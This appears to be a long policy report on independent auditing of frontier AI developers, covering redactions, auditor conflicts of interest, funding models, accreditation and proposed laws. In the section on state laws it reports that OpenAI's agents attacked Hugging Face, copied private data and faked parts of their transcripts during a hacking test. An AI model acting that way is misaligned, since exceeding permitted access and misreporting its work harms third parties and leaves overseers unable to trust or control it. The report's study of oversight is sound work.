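In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought readers would have learned more if Anthropic had called the result roughly two instead of less than two.

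Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, so an auditor allowed to publish only whether the claim was supported might have approved it. But a reader could easily have taken the statement to mean 1.5, and would not have known that Anthropic thought 2 was plausible. METR could correct that impression only because it was free to publish some of the evidence.

#### A request from Parliament

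Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic on November 27 for the full version of METR's assessment. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying that the missing information is commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

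Byrne (2026) replied by letter that day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne argued that a reason not to publish something is not necessarily a reason to withhold it from a parliamentary committee, and that Anthropic's explanation reinforced concerns that developers put competition before public safety.

Anthropic's reason is better than ordinary commercial secrecy. It has called for developers to slow down, and publishing methods that helped its rivals speed up would undermine that aim. But this is mainly an argument against publication. Sharing the document with a committee that could keep it confidential would pose a much smaller risk, though the members would probably need expert help to judge the evidence.

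Another auditor could also read the full version under the same confidentiality terms as METR and publish only whether it agreed. That would give the public a second opinion without revealing any more of Anthropic's methods. The check would be stronger if the second auditor could also say what it disagreed with.

### Pressures outside the contract

Even an auditor with broad permission to publish needs the developer's employees to be willing to talk. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns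 or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was the manner of communication. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages and the policies. Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job includes talking to an auditor could still share a file that the company had told staff not to share, and OpenAI could have enforced a vague rule more strictly against people who had criticised it.

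The effect on other employees may be similar in either case. Someone who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong can't be sure which conversations are safe, and may decide to say less. OpenAI could reduce that uncertainty by writing down which subjects staff may discuss with each auditor and how they should send documents, and by promising not to fire anyone for an honest mistake. The list of approved employees in Apollo's pilot has other faults, but it may help here because the people on it at least know they may speak.

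A government can pressure its own testers without a contract. The American testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is an independent division of the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. The administration has also reportedly ordered the centre to pause its public reports.

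The White House has legitimate reasons to want test results quickly, for instance if a model can break into government systems. The arrangement's informality is more worrying, because it may leave little record of what officials asked the centre to change or hold back. If the centre has also stopped publishing, the public will not see findings that the White House sees. This could also benefit the developers it tests, since unfavourable results would stay private.

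These reports weaken one argument for leaving the most sensitive tests to public bodies. A government tester does not need a developer's goodwill the way METR does, but it may need permission from politicians who want the developer to succeed.

### How openly auditors now speak about access

The best-known auditors speak quite openly. METR has disclosed a veto that Anthropic did not use and redactions that removed most of its best evidence. Transluce has said that its access at OpenAI is not comparable to an employee's, and Apollo publicly complained about the scope of its pilot while the work was under way.

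Auditors can also publish harsh findings. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed based on the company's evidence alone.

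All these examples come from a few established nonprofits. The people who told Reuters about the publication talks spoke anonymously, which suggests that some of those involved did not feel free to discuss the terms. Very little is known about the terms smaller firms work under.

An auditor's silence about its access is hard to interpret, because the auditors with the worst access may be the least free to describe it. Suppose four of ten auditors are allowed to describe their access and say it was good, while the other six say nothing. The six may also have had good access and seen no reason to write about it. But the developers they audited may have refused them important records and then forbidden them to mention it. In that case most of the audits had serious gaps, even though every public statement about access was favourable.

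If an auditor summarizes the developer's redaction rights in every report, readers will notice when the summary is missing and find the omission easier to interpret. METR opened both its October and November documents with a summary of Anthropic's redaction rights, although Anthropic had redacted nothing in October.

### Audit cards

In *Audit Cards* (2025), Leon Staufer, Mick Yang, Anka Reuel and Stephen Casper propose that auditors publish this kind of information in a standard form. They based the form on earlier research, interviews and existing rules for AI. Most of the published evaluation reports they examined left out important context, such as the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access to the model.

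An audit card covers six subjects. The table shows how the auditor who received seven of ten training records might fill one in.

| Subject | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Who the auditor is | A firm of 12 people that receives 40% of its income from this developer |
| Scope | Whether training rewarded deception, in models released this year |
| Methods | Automated search of all the records received, and human review of 200 samples |
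| Access and resources | Seven of ten training records requested, three weeks, no interviews |
| Integrity of the process | The developer chose which records to provide and removed one fault from the report |
| Review | No other organisation has checked the findings |

These entries would let a reader see that the conclusion applies to only seven runs and that the developer may have held back the worst three, without revealing how the developer trains its models. Someone comparing several audits could also see whether one developer regularly gave less access than its competitors.

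The card would be most useful if auditors had to fill in every subject and could write "not permitted to say". Readers could then tell whether an auditor was forbidden to describe its access or had forgotten to mention it. They still wouldn't know what the developer was hiding, or whether it had a good reason.

An auditor can fill in a card honestly only if its contract allows it to, so auditors would need to negotiate that permission before they start work. A developer is more likely to agree then, because neither side knows what the audit will find. After an embarrassing result, the developer has a reason to object to any entry that would draw attention to it.

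## Who pays and chooses auditors, and who checks their competence

The firm on the example audit card earned 40% of its income from the developer it was auditing. In financial auditing, a client usually counts as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees, according to Brundage and colleagues. That limit is hard to apply to AI because there are few leading developers. An auditor that earned all its fees in equal shares from six developers would get about 17% from each. To bring each developer's share down to 10%, it would have to earn 40% of its income from other work.

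Money is also only one part of independence. An auditor can be free of a developer in one way and tied to it in another, so it makes sense to check five conditions separately:

- Funding: the auditor doesn't need the developer's money, and its pay never depends on what it finds.
- Choice: the developer can't pick the auditor it expects to be most lenient.
- Other business: the auditor has no other important dealings with the developer or its rivals.
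- Personal ties: the people doing the audit have no shares in the developer, job offers from it or close relationships with its staff.
- Control of method: the auditor decides what to test, how to test it and what counts as a failure.

### Auditors with other business

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture falls short on the first three conditions. Anthropic chose the firm and pays it, and the two companies do a lot of other business together. Stanciuc reports that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and training in Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture earns money by helping other companies use the models that its AI business, Faculty, will audit. A finding that Claude was unsafe could cost Accenture sales, even if someone else paid for the audit.

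A limit on fees would not address this. Even if Accenture received all of the $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to invest, that would be well under 1% of its revenue, which is tens of billions of dollars a year. Accenture's size does have one advantage, since it could afford to lose the audit contract, while a small firm might not survive the loss. But Accenture clearly doesn't meet the condition in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter that auditors have no "other significant commercial business" with the developer. Giving Faculty's auditors separate managers and bonuses would help, but they would still work for a company that profits from Claude.

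The interpretability company Goodfire, one of OpenAI's first four embedded auditors, has dealt with two developers. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell. A sale would have turned an outside auditor into an internal team. Turning down that much money suggests that Goodfire's owners value its independence, but they also know that the company they are auditing might make another offer.

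Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, as *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out. If Anthropic still holds that stake, Goodfire is examining the inside of models made by its part-owner's main rival. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A rival's stake in an auditor creates different risks from a stake held by the audited developer, because the auditor might be too harsh or might pass secrets to the rival.

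### The criticism of METR's ties

METR's position is almost the reverse of Accenture's. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of the leading developers. It does use free tokens from developers, who could stop providing them. But most of the criticism of METR concerns its staff.

Curi reported in September 2026 that critics had faulted individuals at METR for their close ties to the companies they examine and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the research on catastrophic risks from AI. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that it doesn't take funding from the developers and that Christiano joined the board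 after the investigation ended.

That reply establishes that the investigator's husband was not on the board during the work, but not whether he and OpenAI had begun to discuss the position. Nothing published suggests that the relationship softened the report, which embarrassed OpenAI, but readers could have judged this better if they had known about any such discussions.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR's staff would probably fail the independence test for accountants, who generally count as conflicted if they have lived with or dated the people they audit. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but disclosure doesn't make it easier for its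 staff to criticise their friends.

A friendship with someone at OpenAI might make an auditor too lenient, while a strong prior belief that AI could cause a catastrophe might make one too severe. METR's record of criticising developers is some reassurance about leniency but none about severity. Its October conclusion that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low is better evidence that it isn't too severe.

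*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects to the structure of the whole field, in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund auditors, and staff move between the companies, charities and auditors. Bak-Coleman compares this to an oil industry in which charities linked to BP and Shell pay for environmental inspectors, and applies a test from METR's own policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew about every conflict of interest would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman argues that the public has little reason to accept such auditors as independent, however honest they are. The paper neither shows nor claims that a donor changed any finding.

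AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading developers are well suited to judge what models can do. They have a point, because few other people have ever seen a large training run. This explains why auditors as a group have so many ties to developers, but an organisation with 25 technical staff can usually keep someone with ties to a developer off that developer's audit.

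### Financial auditing as a test case

Companies have long paid their own financial auditors, so accounting has the most experience with an arrangement like Anthropic's with Accenture. Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for audit work in 2000 and $27 million for other services. Andersen would have risked losing both the audit fees and the other fees if it had refused to approve Enron's accounts.

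Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors, not the managers, now hires them. The act bars auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards, inspects auditors' work and can punish them.

These rules have not completely solved the problem. Brundage and colleagues write that financial auditing turned into "rubber stamping" before the 2008 crisis, and that companies' freedom to choose their auditors has repeatedly caused trouble in other industries too. AI auditing has the same payment arrangement without most of the protections. No body like the PCAOB inspects AI auditors, and Accenture sells services based on the product it will audit. Financial auditors can also qualify their opinion, or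 decline to give one, if a client withholds important records. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors, similarly, to draw an unfavourable conclusion when a developer refuses access without a good reason.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat changed how pollution auditors were chosen and paid. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment doesn't show how much the payment mattered by itself. A pollution reading is also easier to check than a judgement about whether an AI model has hidden goals.

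### Five ways to pay

The table compares the main options for AI.

| Who pays | Effect on independence | Effect on the supply of auditors |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The auditor may soften its findings to keep the contract | Money can arrive quickly and in large amounts |
| A levy on all developers | No single developer can cut off an auditor, but the industry may press for a small levy | Steady income that can grow with the industry |
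| Government | The auditor doesn't need developers' money, but politicians may interfere | Large budgets are possible, but public salaries may be too low |
| Philanthropy | The auditor has no contract to protect, but donors may have strong views or stakes in AI companies | Depends on a few donors and could shrink suddenly |
| Insurers | They want accurate estimates of the losses they cover, and have less reason to care about others | Grows only if developers buy insurance |

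**Developers.** Apollo Research, unlike METR, generally charges its clients the market price. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) defends this as fair pay for skilled work until the field has better arrangements. Apollo refuses pay that depends on results, and beyond its contract fees it takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. It also keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. These rules guard against obvious bribes, but an auditor may still go easy on a client in the hope of another contract.

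A levy would not have to be large. At AVERI's planned budget of about $464,000 per employee, the 144 auditors in the earlier staffing example would cost about $67 million a year, or $11 million for each of six developers. Anthropic alone expects to invest about 18 times that every year in its work with Accenture. A levy would help less if developers could still choose which auditor their money goes to, because auditors would keep competing to please them. The body that collects the money should also assign the auditors, or at least approve the choice.

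**Governments** can already pay for a lot of testing. Brundage and colleagues put the UK AI Security Institute's funding at £66 million a year, several times what METR said it could use well in 2026. But ministers can redirect a public body or stop it from publishing, as the reports about the American testing centre suggest. A government could reduce this risk by funding private auditors through an independent agency, with a budget fixed for several years.

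**Philanthropy** has paid for much of METR's work, and METR considers independent funding crucial to its freedom to choose its research. But philanthropic funding has also left the field dependent on a fairly small group of donors, who can decide which risks auditors study even if they don't want to influence a particular audit. An organisation whose donors mostly fear a loss of control over AI may have little money to investigate chatbots that encourage self-harm.

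**Insurers** have a direct reason to want accurate audits, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues call them natural customers for auditors, although two of the paper's co-authors work at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which would benefit. The incentive stops at the limit of the policy. An insurer that covers $100 million of damage loses the same amount whether an accident costs $100 million or $100 billion, so it has no financial reason to pay for research into the larger disaster. Insurance would not be entirely free of the field's personal ties either. According to Bak-Coleman, one of the two co-authors, AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani, is on METR's board.

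Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, but they wanted progress towards those alternatives by the end of 2026. In September, Anthropic was still paying Accenture directly because, as Stanciuc reports, neither pooled nor government funding existed yet. For now, the most practical choice may be a mixture in which developers pay for routine tests, which need a lot of staff, and a levy or government pays for the audits whose results matter most to the public.

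### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to set minimum conditions for audits in a standard called AEF-1. The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the auditor, and payment must not depend on the results. Auditors must be free to choose their methods and must disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. They must also state who they are, what they examined, and how the developer limited their access and publication. A checklist lets readers compare an audit with these conditions.

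The forum's letter names three early adopters: Transluce, for an evaluation of how models affect mental health; METR, for its *Frontier Risk Report*; and SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses biological risks. All three were founding members of the forum, so their adoption shows that auditors are willing to follow their own standard, but not that developers will accept it. METR also says on its *Careers* page that it contributed to AEF-1. Experts commonly write the technical rules for their own profession, but outsiders usually have more reason to trust a standard if people from outside the field helped set its rules on conflicts of interest.

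Bak-Coleman found several gaps in those rules. One checklist question is whether staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors. An auditor who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* considers competing interests relevant if they occurred within the 48 months before submission.

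The gap has already affected published reports. METR's November assessment of Anthropic involved someone who was discussing a job with the company, yet the answer to the question was "No". Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so METR evidently told readers about the talks even though the question did not cover them. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist does not list his recent job there. A former OpenAI consultant listed as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card later co-wrote Transluce's mental-health report, which evaluated the same model.

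AEF-1 also doesn't expressly forbid a developer from controlling a rival's auditor. According to Bak-Coleman, it also doesn't require auditors to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies, and it is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues. Most of these gaps would be easy to close. The forum could ask about jobs, consulting and discussions of possible employment over the previous four years, and extend the ban on control to competitors of the company being audited. Disclosing donors' investments would be harder, because an auditor may not know what a foundation's founder owns.

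Whether an auditor controls its methods is even harder to answer with a yes or no. METR could truthfully say that it chose its methods at OpenAI, but a reader might not realise that OpenAI had already limited the first phase to one training run. Apollo has one useful protection here, according to the passages of its terms that Mowshowitz quotes. If OpenAI declines to confirm something Apollo learned from an employee, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how this limits its conclusions.

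### Who certifies auditors

An independent auditor can still be bad at the job. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a 2022 study of algorithm auditors by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, catalogued 438 individuals and 189 organisations connected to such work, and drew on a survey of 152 people and interviews with 10 leaders in the field. Its recommendations included compulsory independent audits against clear standards, and a formal way to evaluate auditors and perhaps accredit them. Most of those auditors worked on narrower systems than today's leading models, so the size of the catalogue is a poor guide to how many people could audit OpenAI or Anthropic.

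Some accreditation exists, but it mostly concerns how organisations are run. Accreditation bodies approve firms to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A company can earn the certificate by having sound procedures for dealing with risk, without anyone establishing that its latest model is safe. In late 2025, Apollo was working towards this certificate and two information security checks. These could reassure developers that Apollo will protect their secrets, but they wouldn't show whether it can detect a model that hides its goals.

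Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, has a serious gap because it calls for outside assessments without defining who is qualified to do them. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with very different audits. One might hire a firm that helped design the safeguards it is judging, and agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and independent reviews of auditors' work.

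Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. If developers had to hire accredited auditors, Schellman would probably gain customers, and nonprofits without accreditation might lose access to developers. The gap in checks on auditors' competence is still real, and Desai concedes, against the firm's interest, that experience with company controls doesn't automatically qualify someone to judge every aspect of an AI system. Desai cites as progress a joint service from AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. It combines an accountant's examination of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

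Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with a basic certificate covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and additional qualifications for specialists in subjects such as biosecurity or alignment. They also want a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB to inspect auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. The nonprofit could check an auditor's work by giving a second auditor the same access and seeing whether they reach similar conclusions. Its board would include many people from outside AI and auditing, and several governments could appoint and remove members, to stop the industry or one government from taking it over.

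An accrediting body could test candidates with auditing games, in which they look for a flaw that the examiners have planted in a model. A written exam would be a poor test of this. Auditing games would work for some skills, but even skilled researchers misclassified most of the models in the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game. An exam that hard might fail everyone, and an easier one could certify people for work that nobody can yet do reliably. For such work, the body could accredit auditors to run specified tests without certifying that they can rule out the danger.

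### Strict rules in a small field

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time at organisations that specialise in testing the safety of the most capable AI. Every rule on who may audit excludes some of them, and many of the best qualified have worked for a developer or own shares in one. Those shares are often hard to sell because many developers are still private companies.

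The wording of a rule on auditors who recently worked for developers affects how many auditors remain available. Suppose there are 200 qualified auditors, and 80 of them have left one of six developers in the past two years. A rule that barred all recent employees from auditing would leave 120. A rule that barred them only from auditing their former employer would leave about 187 for any one company, if the 80 came equally from the six. A rule that made them disclose the job would exclude nobody, but readers would have to decide how much to discount the findings.

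The narrower rule wouldn't cover someone who left OpenAI angry and now audits Anthropic, or who hopes to work at Anthropic next. But those risks are smaller than the risk of people judging their own work, and disclosure may be enough to address them. A ban makes more sense for the person who leads the audit and signs the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could do a specific technical task as subcontractors, and that lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit. American heart associations use a similar compromise when they write medical guidelines. Bak-Coleman notes that an expert with ties to a company whose product competes with one being discussed can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

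Accreditation could shrink the field in another way if it mainly rewarded expensive paperwork. Large consultancies could afford the paperwork more easily than a nonprofit of 20 researchers who are better at testing models. Brundage and colleagues would let people without accreditation do limited technical work under an accredited lead, and offer extra training to academics who already have many of the skills. New organisations could also start with provisional accreditation for narrow audits, and an inspector could repeat part of their first few audits before approving them for larger ones.

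## What laws and agreements require

Auditors and developers still negotiate most conditions of an AI audit, including its scope, the auditor's access and the right to publish. Laws could settle some of these in advance. Illinois has passed a law requiring yearly audits, Congress is considering a stricter one, and six companies have promised the White House they will hire auditors.

The table compares the main laws and agreements. It includes New York City's Local Law 144, which covers hiring software rather than leading AI models, because the law has been in force long enough to show how an audit requirement can fail. The entries for Illinois, Virginia and two of the three California laws are based on *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on several of these laws.

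| | Outside audit required? | Who chooses the auditor | Access guaranteed | What the company must publish | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Promised | The company | None; the company sets the scope | Reports go to a board committee | No legal penalty |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (proposed) | Yes, yearly | The developer | Everything "reasonably necessary" | Summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million a day, court order |
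| FRONTIER Act, assessment (proposed) | Yes, with reports at least every six months | The developer, from licensed auditors | Unredacted records, staff and systems, on request | Summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million a day, court order |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly | The developer arranges the audit | The law sets access rules | Audit results | No penalty in the Transparency Coalition's account |
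| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No; they set up standards and a register for auditors | Only registered auditors may do AI audits | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Virginia HB 797 | No; it orders a study of licensing | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| California SB 53 | No | The developer, if it wants one | None | Safety framework, and how far outsiders took part in assessing a model | A penalty only if the developer breaks its own framework |
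| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Outside evaluations, with exceptions | The developer | "Appropriate" access | Summaries, where necessary | Possible fine if the developer also breaches the EU's AI Act |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Yes, yearly | The employer | None | Summary of results | Up to $1,500 per violation |

### The White House Accord

President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" in the name refers to AI in general. Each company promised "robust internal controls", an "independent external auditor" to assess whether they work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert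 and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding".

According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies agreed to do three things by December 31: form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance, but the agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

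Companies are therefore supposed to hire auditors a month before they have the standards that the auditors will check. An auditor could use that month to point out weaknesses in the draft standards, but if it helped write them, it would later be judging its own work.

*Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) criticises the accord for letting companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company could keep its promise by hiring a respected firm to check only the filters on its public chatbot, without letting anyone examine the models it uses internally. The accord gives auditors no new rights, though it may create work for them.

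### Two audits in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would give auditors such rights. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on July 23, 2026, and it went to two House committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Its prospects are uncertain. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). OpenAI supports parts of the act, the first time it has backed a federal requirement for outside audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

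The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for two kinds of audit. The first is a yearly compliance audit for developers that, over three years, have spent at least $1 billion on AI development and had revenues above $50 million. The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own published framework for managing catastrophic risk, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

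The second, called an assessment, evaluates whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. It applies to developers that have spent at least $10 billion and had revenues above $5 billion over the same period, and it covers models they use only internally. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a material risk of certain incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

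That test could be very hard to apply. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits but might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. The model passes if the chance of disaster is 1%, which makes the expected loss $10 billion, but fails if the chance is 10%, which makes it $100 billion. Auditors have no reliable way to tell a 1% chance from a 10% chance, and people who are good at testing models are not necessarily good at forecasting their economic benefits.

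**Access.** The bill would require developers to give both kinds of auditor timely access to the records, staff and systems "reasonably necessary" for the work. That is much broader than the access OpenAI has agreed to in its pilots, although a developer could still dispute what is necessary. Developers could also require auditors to work on their premises and restrict their notes. In an assessment, such rules would have to be "narrowly tailored" to protect secrets, and the auditor would have to describe any material limit on its access in the report, which would make some meta-transparency compulsory.

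The auditor would send each assessment to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the government's copy first. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a redacted version and describe what it removed and why. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could request a review of redactions they consider too broad. Under these rules, the public might still not have seen most of the best evidence in METR's November assessment of Anthropic, but the government could have read it.

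The rules for compliance audits are less clear. Under one passage, the developer sends the government a redacted report, but another requires an unredacted copy of anything published with redactions. Congress would need to settle which applies. In both kinds of audit, the developer publishes the report, and the bill does not expressly give auditors a right to publish their findings themselves.

A developer that refused access would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, or at most $365 million a year for one violation. That is less than 0.04% of the value of a trillion-dollar company, so a developer that large might pay it to keep an important secret. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order the developer to comply, which would probably matter more than the penalty.

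Under the bill, developers would still choose and pay their auditors. For compliance audits, they could not make payment depend on the results, and neither side could have a "financial interest" in the other. The bill does not define the term, so it is unclear whether Accenture could audit Anthropic while selling services based on Anthropic's model, Claude.

The bill does not forbid making an auditor's payment for an assessment depend on the results, and it leaves conflicts of interest to later regulations. The government would license these auditors, who could lose their licences if models they approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. This gives them a reason to be strict. However, the bill protects them from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. That protection may attract firms that would otherwise find the work too risky,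 but it removes one of the usual reasons for an auditor to be careful.

The federal bill is also meant to override state laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Developers would have a year to arrange their first federal compliance audit, so Illinois's audit requirement could disappear before the federal one took effect, unless Congress timed the change to avoid a gap.

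### State laws and the Hugging Face attack

Illinois has gone furthest of the three states that the Transparency Coalition describes. Its law requires yearly independent audits of the leading developers and sets rules for access, record-keeping and publication. California and Virginia have focused first on the auditors. In California, SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups on auditor standards, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia has directed a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, which lawmakers may consider in early 2027.

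California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use outside assessors. It does not require audits. An earlier draft would have required them every year from 2030, but legislators removed that provision. If a developer promised an audit in its framework and then refused to allow one, the state could penalise it for violating the framework.

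SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face does not clearly fit any of the law's four definitions of such an incident.

| Incident that developers must report | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Someone gets at a leading model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury | The agents copied private data, but there were no reported injuries |
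| A catastrophic risk comes true, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage | Nothing published suggests harm on this scale |
| A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | OpenAI arguably lost control, but there were no reported injuries |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Some agents faked parts of their transcripts during a hacking test |

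The last definition is the most open to dispute. The exception for tests may not apply, because OpenAI was testing whether its agents could hack, not whether they would deceive it. But OpenAI could argue that the fakes investigators found were small and obvious, and did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill drops the condition that someone must be hurt, so developers would have to report any loss of control of a leading model within 72 hours. OpenAI connected the attack with its agents on July 20, so its report would have been due on July 23, the day the sponsors introduced the bill. The report would have been confidential, but the government could then have ordered an extra assessment. Outside investigators would not have needed an invitation from OpenAI and could have asked why staff let the test continue after the June warning.

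### "Appropriate" access in Europe

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models and to give those outsiders "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code does not explain what "appropriate" means in practice. Access that follows "best practice" can be enough to meet the requirement.

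If best practice means whatever most developers do, developers can keep the standard low by all offering little access. A developer could point to the short tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as normal. Charnock and colleagues suggest basing the level of access on the model instead. Black-box access and basic information might be enough for a minor update to an existing model. A developer would offer grey-box access for a significant jump in abilities, and white-box access for a still larger advance or when its decision to release the model depends on the test results. Regulators would still have to decide what counts as a significant jump, preferably before the developer knows how its model will perform.

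The code also lets a developer go ahead without outside evaluators if it looked for them early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty in its own risk assessment. This exception is sensible when no auditor is free, but a developer could also qualify for it by discouraging applicants with poor access or too little time. Regulators could check for this by asking auditors why they did not apply.

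### What happened in New York

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law requires employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion decisions to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, and to publish a summary of the audit. The main measure is the impact ratio, which compares the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

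*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the legally required notices to applicants on the websites of 391 employers. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated hiring tools, and others could decide that their tools did not count, because the city's rules cover only tools that largely replace human judgement or outweigh other factors. An employer could say that its recruiters made the real decisions, and outsiders had no easy way to check.

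Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that the law had not created an effective system of audits. Auditors described practical and cultural obstacles to getting data. The law makes employers responsible for the audits, but the company that sells the tool may hold much of the information, and neither is legally required to give auditors everything they want. The interviewees also disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

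Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller reported that the city agency in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

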